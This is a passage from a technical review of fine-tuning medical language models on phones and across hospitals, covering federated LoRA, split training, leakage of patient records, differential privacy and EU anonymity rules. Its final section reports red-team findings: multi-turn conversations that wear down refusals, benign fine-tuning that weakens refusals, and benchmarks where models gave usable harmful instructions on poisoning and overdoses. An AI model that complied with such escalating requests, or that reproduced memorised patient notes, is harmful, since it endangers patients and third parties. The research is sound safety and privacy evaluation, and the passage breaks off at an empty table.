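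A phone answering 20 questions a day with MedPsy would use as much energy on answers in three days as training one adapter takes, and about 140 times that much in a year. But if the phone trained a new adapter of the same size every night, training would use more than twice as much energy as the day's 20 answers.

Answer length strongly affects energy use. MedPsy and the Qwen3 model it started from generate tokens at nearly the same speed on the laptop, but a typical answer takes MedPsy 738 tokens and Qwen3 2,727. MedPsy's shorter answers save 685 joules each, so 39 answers on the laptop save as much energy as the iPhone used to train its adapter.

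## Sharing the training between hospitals, phones and servers

A single phone or clinic often has too little data for training, as the film-tagging tests by Geyko and colleagues showed. Other devices have enough data but too little memory or computing power.

Two ways of sharing the work are common. In federated fine-tuning, several sites each train an adapter on their own records, and a server averages the adapters. In server-assisted training, the phone runs only the forward pass of a frozen model, and a server trains a small additional network on the activations the phone sends. Both keep the records on site but send the server adapters or activations computed from them.

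### A federated round

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, describe the procedure for hospitals. All sites start with the same frozen base model, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current adapter matrices, *A* and *B*, to the participating sites.
2. Each site trains them on its own records for a set number of steps.
3. The sites return their new versions of *A* and *B*.
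4. The server averages each matrix, giving more weight to sites with more records, and starts the next round with the result.

For example, a hospital with 3,000 notes counts three times as much as one with 1,000. If an adapter weight is 0.2 at the larger hospital and 0.6 at the smaller one, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Adapters are small enough to send over an ordinary internet connection. Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026), in *Capacity over TFLOPS*, calculated from the architecture of a model with 27 billion weights that a rank-8 adapter takes 11.3 MB, compared with 54.4 GB for the weights themselves. They assumed adapters on two matrices per block and did no federated training.

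They ran the model on the main processors of two consumer machines, where it fitted into main memory at 4 bits per weight but generated only 0.6 to 2.4 tokens per second. Training also needs a backward pass, so computing time on such machines is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the network.

Adapters on more matrices are larger but still manageable. Li, Chen and colleagues used a rank-16 adapter on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The adapter had 42 million weights, or about 160 MB in 32-bit numbers. Two sites exchanging it in both directions over two rounds transferred 1.25 GB, compared with the 239 GB needed to send the whole model each time.

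### Why averaging the matrices gives the wrong update

LoRA adds the product *BA* to the model's weights, but the server averages *B* and *A* separately. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with *B* = *A* = 1 at one hospital and *B* = *A* = 3 at the other. The two updates are 1 and 9, so their mean is 5, but the averaged matrices are both 2, which gives an update of 4.

For two sites with equal weight, the difference between the correct mean and the server's result is

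½(*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂) − ½(*B*₁ + *B*₂) × ½(*A*₁ + *A*₂) = ¼(*B*₁ − *B*₂)(*A*₁ − *A*₂).

In the example, this is ¼ × (−2) × (−2) = 1. The error disappears if either matrix is the same at both sites, and grows as the matrices differ more. It can occur even when both sites have learned the same update. With *B* = 1 and *A* = 3 at one site and *B* = 3 and *A* = 1 at the other, both updates are 3, but the averaged matrices again give 4.

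Sites start each round from the same matrices, so short rounds limit the error. However, *CFLoRA* (2026) warns that the error compounds from round to round.

The server could average the products instead, but it could not generally split the result back into an *A* and a *B* of the original size, as *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) points out. The mean of ten rank-16 updates can have a rank of up to 160. There are several ways around this:

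- **Correct the base model.** *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) averages the matrices separately and adds the missing difference (the 1 in the example) to the frozen weights. The result is exact, but the base model changes every round, which is awkward if its weights have only 4 bits.
- **Approximate the mean.** *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) averages the products and keeps the closest matrix of the permitted rank, which loses some of the update.
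- **Take turns.** *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA* (2025) trains one matrix at a time. While every site has the same *A*, averaging *B* gives the exact mean update.
- **Share only one matrix.** In *Selective Aggregation*, the sites share *A* and keep their own *B*, so each site ends up with a different model.
- **Restrict what the sites train.** *CFLoRA* applies a shared mask to the matrices that makes separate averaging exact. Sites can still use different ranks.

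### Clinical notes from several sites

Li, Chen and colleagues averaged the matrices separately, and the error seems to have done little harm over their two rounds. They treated existing collections of annotated US clinical notes as separate hospitals. The model had to mark medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs, and a term counted only if its boundaries and category were exactly right. These are the F1 scores for the 8-billion-weight Llama model:

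| Test notes | Sites in training | No fine-tuning | Federated | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, included in training | 2 | 0.345 | 0.850 | 0.856 |
| MIMIC-III, included in training | 3 | 0.345 | 0.803 | 0.840 |
| UTP, new to the model | 2 | 0.256 | 0.840 | 0.852 |
| Yale, new to the model | 3 | 0.397 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

Federated training scored nearly as well as training on all the notes pooled in one place. Adding a third site lowered the score on MIMIC-III with either approach, so a hospital does not automatically gain from more partners. The Yale test was small, with 291 sentences from four patients' records.

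The benefit over training at a single hospital is less certain. On identifying relations between marked terms in MIMIC-III, the model scored 0.860 after federated training and 0.648 after single-site training. But the single-site score is an average over models trained at each of the two sites, including one trained without any MIMIC-III notes, so it underestimates what a hospital could achieve by training on its own records.

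MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* reports that, in a study of models for electronic health records, multi-site training most helped hospitals with little data of their own.

The federated scores in the table come from a version that also weights sites by quality. The server tests each site's adapter on a small set of notes, for example five, and multiplies the site's weight by *e*^(−loss). If two sites of equal size have losses of 0.5 and 1.0, their shares are 62% and 38%. This reduces the influence of badly labelled data, but it could penalise a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test notes.

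Training on texts of up to 800 tokens was feasible on modest hardware, taking 14 GB of graphics memory and about seven hours of computing. But no hospitals trained together, so the study did not test unreliable networks, differing computers or the agreements that hospitals would need.

### Federated training on mixed devices

*EdgeFlowerTune* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested federated methods on four Android phone models and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano. Each of the five device types made up 20 of the 100 participants, and the server chose ten participants at random for each round. The tasks were general language tests on texts of only 64 or 128 tokens, and the main model was Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights.

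Accuracy clearly improved more when participants shared the training than when they trained alone. On questions about social situations, the model's accuracy was 56.0% before fine-tuning, 59.3% after training on one participant's data, 66.6% after federated training and 68.1% after training on pooled data. On the three tasks the paper describes in detail, federated LoRA achieved 85% to 90% of the improvement from pooled data, compared with 27% to 52% for training on one participant's data.

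The cost was high. To reach 66% on the social questions, three of the methods needed:

| Method | Time | Data transferred | Energy | Peak memory per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated LoRA | 94.9 hours | 94.4 GB | 4,643 kJ | 3.5 GB |
| Smaller adapters on weaker devices | 29.9 hours | 91.4 GB | 1,464 kJ | 2.6 GB |
| SplitLoRA | 1.3 hours | 31.0 GB | 66 kJ | 1.2 GB |

With ordinary federated LoRA, the last two percentage points took 60 of the 95 hours. SplitLoRA is much faster because each device runs only the model's first layer and a server runs the rest. The device sends activations to the server, and the server sends gradients back.

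Slow phones hold up the faster devices. In a test with science questions, federated LoRA took 20 hours when all participants were Jetsons and 156 hours with an equal mix of devices, although the accuracy was the same. The server probably had to wait for the slowest participant in each round. SplitLoRA took just under five hours in both cases.

The absolute figures should be read with caution, because the paper gives about 1 hour for an undisturbed run in one table and 158 hours in another for the same combination of model and task. The energy figures add little to the times, since dividing energy by time gives the same average power, 13.6 watts, for all three methods in the table above.

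Memory was a firmer limit, as every method except SplitLoRA ran out of it with Gemma 3 1B. Geng and colleagues left out iPhones because iOS tends to terminate memory-intensive background programs.

### Letting a server do the backward pass

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MobiLLM*, keep the whole base model on the device but move all the trainable weights to a server. These weights form a side network, a chain of small adapters that runs alongside the base model. A training step works as follows:

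1. The device runs a few texts forward through the frozen model.
2. It compresses the activations from the model's blocks to 4 bits per value and sends them to the server, along with the correct answers (the labels).
3. The server feeds the activations into the side network and calculates the loss.
4. The server runs the backward pass through the side network and updates its weights.

The device needs no backward pass because no gradient has to pass through the base model. The base model's weights never change, so the device can start on the next texts without waiting for the server. After training, the device can download the side network and use it locally.

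Fine-tuning OPT-1.3B with MobiLLM on 16 texts of 256 tokens took 4.5 GB of memory on the device, barely more than running the model. LoRA took 14.5 GB. MobiLLM averaged 81.3 on eight language tests, compared with 83.0 for LoRA. The devices were an Nvidia Jetson board and a laptop, not phones.

The LoRA figure includes about 12 GB of activations, most of which gradient checkpointing would remove. Song and Tang later trained a slightly larger model on an iPhone using under 0.5 GB of memory, with 4-bit weights and one text at a time. Memory is therefore a weaker reason to involve a server than it was, but a server can still save the phone hours of computation.

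Network traffic is the main drawback. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Eco-MobiLLM* that MobiLLM would send 200 MB for every eight texts and 1,174 GB over a full training run. The 200 MB matches the size of 16-bit activations from all 24 blocks, so the calculation seems to omit MobiLLM's 4-bit compression. With compression, the total would still be roughly 290 GB.

Eco-MobiLLM reduces this to 0.35 GB with two changes. The device sends activations only for the positions that count towards the loss, which is one per text in a classification task. It also sends them only once, and the server stores them for later passes, because a frozen model always produces the same activations for the same text. The saving is smaller when the model has to write text, and training it to summarise conversations still took 36.7 GB.

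### What the server can learn about the records

Li, Wang and colleagues state that the data never leaves the device, but the device also sends the labels to the server. In a classification task, a label may be only "yes" or "no", but when a model learns to write, the label at each position is the next token, so the labels contain the full text. A hospital that trained a model this way to write discharge letters would be sending the letters to the server.

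Even without labels, activations can reveal the input. Different texts almost always produce different activations (*What Does the Server See?*, 2026), so the activations retain the information needed to identify the text. In *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, Politis and Pappas (2026) recovered 94% of the tokens in short passages from the activations of an unprotected GPT-2 model. With one defence in place, they could reconstruct almost no passage perfectly, but they still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens. A clinical note with one wrong word in ten could easily identify a patient.

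Updates from federated training can leak text too. In *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 31% to 44% of short clinical passages exactly. They tested a worst case, with a small model, no defences, gradients for all the weights and a malicious server that had altered the model before sending it out. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) showed that a malicious server can still cause such leaks when participants send only LoRA updates. Hospitals can reduce this risk by checking that the model they receive matches a published version.

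Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. If their updates are 5 and 3 and the secret number is 100, the server receives 105 and −97. It can calculate the sum, 8, but cannot recover either hospital's update.

The method leaves several gaps:

- With only two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from the sum to find the other's.
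- The sum itself may reveal something about the records, and the finished model may have memorised parts of them.
- The server cannot inspect individual updates for errors or sabotage. It also cannot weight sites by quality as Li, Chen and colleagues do, since that requires testing each site's adapter.
- Some corrections for LoRA averaging, such as the one in *FedEx-LoRA*, need the product of each site's matrices, which the server cannot calculate from the sums of *A* and *B*. Training the matrices in turn avoids this problem.

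Sites can also add random noise to their updates. Li, Chen and colleagues found that a small amount hardly affected accuracy, while ten times as much lowered F1 scores by about 5%. They measured the loss of accuracy but not how much harder the noise made it to reconstruct a note. (Differential privacy provides a way to calculate how much noise a given level of protection requires.)

Secure aggregation does not help with server-assisted training, because the server needs the activations for each text. Politis and Pappas recommend assuming that whatever a split model sends is as sensitive as the text itself. A hospital that follows this advice would use only a server it trusts with patient records. If the hospital owns that server, it could send the records there and train the whole model on the server, so splitting the model would add little privacy.

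## What a fine-tuned clinical model reveals about its patients

Training on a hospital's own devices avoids the leaks that can occur when sites exchange model updates, but the finished weights can still contain parts of patient records. Someone who obtains the model, or can only ask it questions, may recover information about patients.

### Why fine-tuning memorises

A model can lower its loss on a training text by learning a pattern that many texts share, such as the usual dose of a drug, or by storing a detail from that one text, such as a patient's date of birth. No general pattern predicts a date of birth, so the model can only get it right by storing it.

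A model's original training covers so much text that a single passage usually has little influence. Fine-tuning uses few records and often repeats them several times. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) trained all 1.5 billion weights of a GPT-2 model on news articles. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, their test recognised 54% of the training articles after one pass and 90% after three. The complete iPhone runs also made three passes, and the Erlangen team may have made about eight passes through letters that still contained patients' names.

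Doctors often copy text from one clinical note into the next, so even a single pass over a patient's notes can train the model on the same sentence many times.

### Three kinds of leak

A fine-tuned model can reveal information about a patient in three ways:

- It repeats text from the patient's record word for word.
- It reacts differently to records it has seen, which allows an attacker to work out whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference). If an HIV clinic trained the model on its own patients, this alone could reveal a diagnosis.
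- It discloses a diagnosis in other words, for instance by writing a note that lists HIV medicines.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, found that models they had fine-tuned on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospitals repeated training text word for word. The models became better at diagnosis but also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the category of patient data that US privacy law covers. When the researchers read 200 outputs, they found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive content, such as stigmatised diagnoses and family relationships. Removing names and dates before training would not have taken these out.

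The test gave the models the beginning of a patient's note, so it simulated an attacker who already had part of the record. Most people who might misuse a model know much less about the patient.

### What an attacker has to know

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (June 2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues measured how leakage depends on what the attacker knows. They trained all 9 billion weights of Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes that included patients' names. The notes came from 26,948 patients at 192 small US family practices. Every patient had a record of at least one of six sensitive conditions: anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, HIV or an abortion. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to an average.

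The model then wrote notes about individual patients, given different amounts of information. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether each note disclosed the condition. Most of its verdicts based only on symptoms were wrong, and a person corrected these. The table gives the average AUROC over the six conditions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how much higher the AUROC was for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it.

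| What the attacker knows | AUROC | Difference due to training |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, plus name and medicines | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the latest appointment | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Appointment details, plus the reason for the visit | 0.72 | below 0.22 |
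| Appointment details, reason, and the doctor's account of the illness | 0.71 | below 0.22 |

The comparison with patients outside the training data matters because a model can guess a likely condition from someone's age, sex or medicines. Training on a patient's notes made no difference with public details alone, but a large difference with appointment details. A relative who sees a confirmation email, or a clerk who handles the bills, may know all of these details.

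Word-for-word copying followed a similar pattern. When the model was given public details, 4.8% of the text it generated matched the patient's own notes in runs of at least 30 tokens, compared with 85.6% when it was given the most information. With appointment details, 95.9% of the generated notes contained at least one such run, and these drew on an average of 2.8 of the patient's past notes.

Much of this copied text is harmless, since family doctors use many standard phrases, such as "negative for chest pain". Ronaghi and colleagues identified these phrases with a list of text patterns and searched the whole training set to see whether each copied passage also appeared in other patients' notes. With appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were standard wording. About 45% of the copied passages appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 5% in those of more than 8,000 patients.

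The remaining text included medical histories and accounts of current illnesses, each specific to a single patient. More than a third of the passages that were both revealing and unique to a patient appeared in several of that patient's notes, so copying between notes probably made them easier for the model to memorise.

Information about abortion and HIV leaked most clearly. With appointment details, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, compared with about 0.62 and 0.50 for patients outside the training data. When the model attributed either to a patient, it was right 98% of the time for abortion and every time for HIV.

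These figures leave out generated notes that did not mention the condition at all. The published rates imply that the model disclosed an abortion for about 58 of the 101 patients who had had one, and HIV for about 31 of the 91 who had it. An attacker would therefore miss about two-thirds of the patients with HIV. Nearly half the patients in the test had HIV, so positive answers would be less reliable among ordinary patients, where HIV is much rarer. If the model wrongly disclosed HIV for one or two of every hundred patients without it, most of its HIV disclosures among ordinary patients would be wrong. The test was too small to rule out such an error rate.

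Stopping after the first pass would probably have avoided some of the leakage. The model predicted new patients' notes best at that point, with a loss of 0.409. By the end of the third pass that loss had risen to 0.447, while the loss on the training notes kept falling as the model got better at reproducing them. Ronaghi and colleagues report leakage only for the model after the third pass.

### Limited but measurable

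In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (October 2025), Nemecek, Yun and colleagues found much weaker leakage from Llemr, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to answer questions about hospital patients. They checked whether Llemr was more confident about 10,000 question-answer pairs from its training data than about 10,000 pairs that were not in it.

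The AUROC was 0.54. The test correctly identified 1.46% of the training pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen pairs, or 146 correct identifications and 100 false ones. Rewording the questions and answers did not weaken the result (1.59%), so an attacker would not need the exact text.

This doesn't contradict the results from the family practices, because Nemecek and colleagues tested whether they could tell if a single question-answer pair was in the training data, not what the model would write about a patient. They also describe their work as preliminary, and later attacks on other models have been much more successful.

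### How far adapters reduce the risk

Ronaghi and colleagues trained all the weights, whereas a phone usually trains only an adapter. Ilić and colleagues compared the two on the same news articles, using a membership test with a false-alarm rate of 1%:

| Model | Training articles recognised, all weights trained | Training articles recognised, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
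| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

LoRA protected the training texts at every model size, but less for larger models. The protection also depended on the text. On a different collection of short news items, the test identified 46.7% of the texts used to fine-tune a Llama 2 model with LoRA.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has the adapter and the public base model. Some texts are easy for any language model to predict, so high confidence alone is weak evidence that a text was in the training data. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model shows what the adapter has added. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned with three passes over 8,000 medical exam questions, this comparison raised the attacks' best AUROC from 0.69 to 0.78. After ten passes, some attacks on Llama 2 were almost perfect. An adapter needs its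 base model to work, so anyone who can use the adapter can make the comparison.

Keeping the adapter small offers little protection on a phone. By Thinking Machines' rough figures, even a small adapter can hold far more information than a few hundred records contain. Savine's thesis *AI Safety* (2024) studied Llama 2 models trained on reports of drug side effects and found that a higher adapter rank led to more memorisation, although the effect levelled off.

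The position of the adapters matters more. Ran and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.77 on news items when every matrix in the blocks had an adapter, but 0.60 when only the attention matrices did. Methods for fine-tuning on phones that save time by adapting few matrices may therefore also protect privacy. On the medical questions, leaving adapters off two of the most revealing types of matrix reduced the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.65 but made the model moderately worse.

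Another option is dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step. In the same study, it reduced the attack's AUROC by up to 0.15 with little effect on performance. Neither defense limits what a better attack might find.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, and the limit holds whatever method an attacker uses. In each training step, the program calculates a separate gradient for every record and clips (shortens) any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights.

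Suppose an adapter has two weights, the program limits each record's gradient to length 1, and two records have the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first gradient has length 5, so the program shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays the same. Their sum is (0.9, 1.2). If the noise is (0.5, −0.7), the program uses (1.4, 0.5) for the update. Without the first record, the sum before noise would have been (0.3, 0.4). The difference between the two sums has length 1, about the same as the noise, so the update reveals little about whether the first record was included.

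Each step gives away a little more, so the program tracks the total as a privacy budget, ε. For every possible result of training,

*P*(result with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(result without the record) + δ,

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A lower ε means stronger protection. Suppose a model that exposes a patient would arise with a probability of one in a million if the patient's record were left out. Ignoring δ, including the record can raise this to at most 2.7 in a million with ε = 1. With ε = 10, it can raise it to about 2%.

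The guarantee covers whatever the program treats as one record. Patients in the family-practice study had an average of 14 notes each. If a program protected each note separately with ε = 1, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes would weaken to ε = 14. To protect patients, the program has to treat all of a patient's notes as one record.

### The cost in accuracy

Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, tested differential privacy on radiology reports, after combining all the reports of each patient. They trained small models with 11 to 42 million weights to recognise 14 labels, such as pneumonia or a fracture, in about 21,000 chest X-ray reports. The best weighted F1 scores, which give common answers more influence than rare ones, were:

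| Training | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| All weights, no privacy protection | 0.96 |
| LoRA, no privacy protection | 0.90 |
| LoRA with differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.89 |

Switching to LoRA reduced accuracy more than adding noise did, but the noise was set for ε = 10, a loose limit on privacy loss that the paper classes as weak privacy. Accuracy fell further with smaller privacy budgets. The paper's noise formula also doesn't depend on the number of training steps, though it should if the budget covers a whole run, so the real protection may be weaker than stated. The weighted score can hide failures to detect rare findings, and the models only assigned labels, which is easier than writing letters.

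The study did not test membership inference, but Ran and colleagues did. They found that even ε = 10 reduced their attacks to close to random guessing, with an AUROC of at most 0.54. A loose mathematical limit can therefore work well against known attacks. However, the model's loss on new medical questions rose from 0.95 to 1.09, and training took 7 to 31 times as long.

Phones have one advantage here because they usually process one text at a time and so already calculate a separate gradient for each. Their main difficulty is that they hold few records. The noise has to be large enough to hide one patient's entire contribution, however many patients there are. With 20,000 patients it largely averages out, but with 50 patients on a phone it could obscure most of what the adapter is supposed to learn.

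### Lost phones, backups and colleagues

Anyone who copies an adapter from a phone has the access that Ran and colleagues assume an attacker has. An adapter with 2.4 million weights takes up about 5 MB when stored as 16-bit numbers, small enough to attach to an email. It contains no readable text, so software that searches files for patients' names would not flag it.

The adapter on a lost phone is as safe as the phone's lock and encryption. If a thief can open the phone and the notes are still on it, the adapter reveals little more than the notes do. The adapter matters more when an app deletes the notes after training, because it may be the only trace of them left.

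Backups can copy an adapter outside the hospital's control without anyone deciding to share it. A hospital that keeps patient notes out of a cloud backup should also exclude adapters and the intermediate versions that training software saves to resume after an interruption. It should also exclude MeZO's log of seeds and slopes, which is as revealing as the trained weights.

An adapter may be most likely to spread between colleagues, since a doctor might want to share a useful writing style. A colleague at the same clinic can often see the appointment list, which provides the details that revealed the most about diagnoses in the family-practice study. With those details and the adapter, the colleague could learn about patients whose records they have no reason to open. An adapter would probably reveal less than the fully trained model in that study, but none of these studies measured leakage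 from an adapter trained on a phone.

### When a model counts as anonymous

In the European Union, the legal position of such a file depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of EU data protection law consistent, addressed this in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. National authorities have to assess each case, and two probabilities must both be insignificant:

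- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether intentionally or not

The assessment has to consider all the means that the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection* explains that these include membership inference. The law firm CMS adds in *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* that the assessment should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. A hospital therefore can't rely only on a plan to keep an adapter on one doctor's phone.

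The opinion sets no numerical threshold for anonymity. The model trained on family-practice notes would almost certainly not count as anonymous, since ordinary appointment details were enough to make it repeat patients' notes. Llemr is harder to judge because the attacks tested on it did barely better than chance but were fairly weak. A hospital that claims its model is anonymous has to document its reasons, and the opinion lists resistance to current attacks among the possible evidence.

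If a model isn't anonymous, data protection law applies to its use as well as its training, including use by a hospital that obtained the model from someone else. Authorities should consider whether that hospital checked that the developer had processed the data lawfully. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect its later use.

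### Deleting one patient's record

Deleting a patient's record does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. The hospital cannot simply subtract that patient's updates either, because every later training step started from weights the record had already influenced.

Further training on other records does not reliably remove what a model has memorised about a patient. Li, Qian and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on new tasks, medical models retained up to 87% of what they had memorised in an earlier round of training. The dependable method is to discard the adapter and train a new one from the base model without the patient's notes. Retraining would take about 84 minutes for the 300 notes in the earlier iPhone estimate, and another 58 hours for the Erlangen letters.

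Retraining requires the other patients' notes, so an app that deletes notes after each night's training cannot do it. The app could instead save a dated copy of the adapter every night and restore the last copy made before the patient's notes arrived. Doing so would discard all later training, and each saved copy would need the same protection as the current adapter.

The hospital also has to find every copy in backups and on colleagues' phones. If the patient's record was used to train a shared task adapter that a server sent to every phone, each phone needs a new version. Personal adapters trained on top of the old version would need retraining too, because they depend on its weights.

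## Unsafe medical advice after fine-tuning

Developers usually give a chat model safety training before they release it. They train it on dangerous requests paired with refusals, warnings or safer alternatives, or reward it for giving such answers. The model stores what it learns from safety training in the same weights as everything else, so later fine-tuning can weaken its refusals even if the new data contain nothing harmful.

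A controlled comparison from January 2026 suggests that medical fine-tuning can do this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested 22 models on Japanese medical ethics. Two of them, the II-Medical models, are medical versions of Qwen3 models that the team also tested:

| Weights | Qwen3, safety score | II-Medical, safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 5.60 | 4.50 |
| 32 billion | 6.40 | 4.85 |

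The scale runs from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest. A score of 1 or 2 means the model gave dangerous or unethical content without refusing. Two other language models scored every answer, and the team averaged their scores. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately on single answers (0.64) but almost perfectly on the models' overall scores (0.975).

Liu and colleagues wrote 2,345 test conversations, five for each combination of 67 Japan Medical Association guidelines and seven strategies for wearing down a model's refusals. Each conversation has three user messages that become steadily more harmful. In one example, the first message was an academic question, and the model's answer scored 10. The second presented the subject as creative work, and the score fell to 6. The third openly asked for the harmful content, and the model complied and scored 1.

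Across all 22 models, the median score fell from about 9.5 after the first message to 6.5 after the second and 5.5 after the third. Both II-Medical models scored below 4 after the third. A single-question test would miss much of this weakness. However, both medical models come from the same developer, and a different training recipe might do less damage.

### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

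An early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples was enough to make it give answers that its safety training had prevented. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also weakened refusals.

The effect of harmless data has two possible explanations. The model's activations may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may still distinguish them while the model refuses less often. Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested these explanations in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Most runs trained a LoRA adapter for 200 steps on 1,600 harmless examples.

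The effect of fine-tuning on safety depended heavily on the kind of training data. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on general instructions and answers, it complied with 34% to 59% when LoRA was used and 53% to 84% when all the weights were trained. After training on school mathematics or medical exam questions, it complied with 1.4% or less. The other models mostly showed the same pattern, although training on mathematics problems also weakened refusals in one of them.

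Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each original model. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, it still separated the two groups almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

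The change appeared a few tokens later, just before the answer begins. There, the probe's scores for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. Cao and colleagues measured the distance as

*d*′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation.

In models whose refusals had clearly weakened, *d*′ at this position was typically 38% of its original value, compared with 87% in the others. Fine-tuning therefore seems to leave the information about harm in place but change how the model starts its answer. The study shows that the drop in *d*′ and the weaker refusals occur together, but it does not show that one causes the other.

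An earlier experiment also suggests that the content of the training answers causes the loss of safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on general questions, once with human-written answers and once with answers the model had generated itself. Training on the model's own answers reduced safety far less, so LoRA and 4-bit weights are unlikely to be the main cause.

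This suggests that exam-style data may be safer for a clinic to use than open-ended advice such as the question-answer pairs on the students' phones. Neither study tested clinical letters. Short training does not protect reliably, because in runs that weakened refusals, about two-fifths of the rise in harmful compliance had typically occurred by step 25 of 200.

### Medical models that became safer

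Medical fine-tuning does not always reduce safety. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (April 2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medicine, and counted how often its responses violated medical ethics.

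Fourteen of the models were medical versions of general models that the study also tested. On average, the medical versions' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower than their counterparts', a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.451). Only seven of the fourteen were safer than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models were safer than the Llama models they came from, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their counterparts. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion.

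The average does not show these opposite effects, and many of the models were already unsafe before fine-tuning. All 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60% in this test. This may be because the robot task required commands in a fixed format, whereas safety training mostly concerns ordinary conversation. The result is therefore weak evidence about how fine-tuning affects a model that reliably refuses harmful requests beforehand.

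The choice of model affected violation rates more than medical training did. The median rate was 72.8% for open models and 23.7% for proprietary ones, although larger and newer open models did better. A hospital that must keep its records on site can usually run only open models.

### High-risk questions and filters

The same medical model can look safe in one test and dangerous in another. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, published a benchmark of 1,100 high-risk medical questions in June 2026. The questions cover ten subjects, including covert poisoning, overdoses and lethal drug interactions, and about 40% imitate a professional request. A language model judged whether each answer was unsafe and whether it gave instructions that someone could act on:

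| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "Medical-Finetuned" version | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.9% | 31.7% |

General safety training did not protect all models equally, since Mistral gave unsafe answers 24 times as often as Llama. The two medical versions of Llama also differed greatly. UltraMedical, which Nakao and Takemoto found safer than Llama at controlling a robot, lost most of its refusals here. A hospital therefore has to test a model in the form its staff will use.

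Medical training can also improve safety if the data include safety examples. Aloe Beta started from a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training, which gave unsafe answers to 59.7% of the questions. Training on a mixture of clinical and safety data lowered this to 23.9%, still far above the 1.6% for Meta's safety-trained version, so the starting model also matters.

As in Aletheia, a separate filter can check each question first. Li, Sun and colleagues compared four filters on the dangerous questions and on 1,000 harmless medical exam questions:

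| Filter | Dangerous questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
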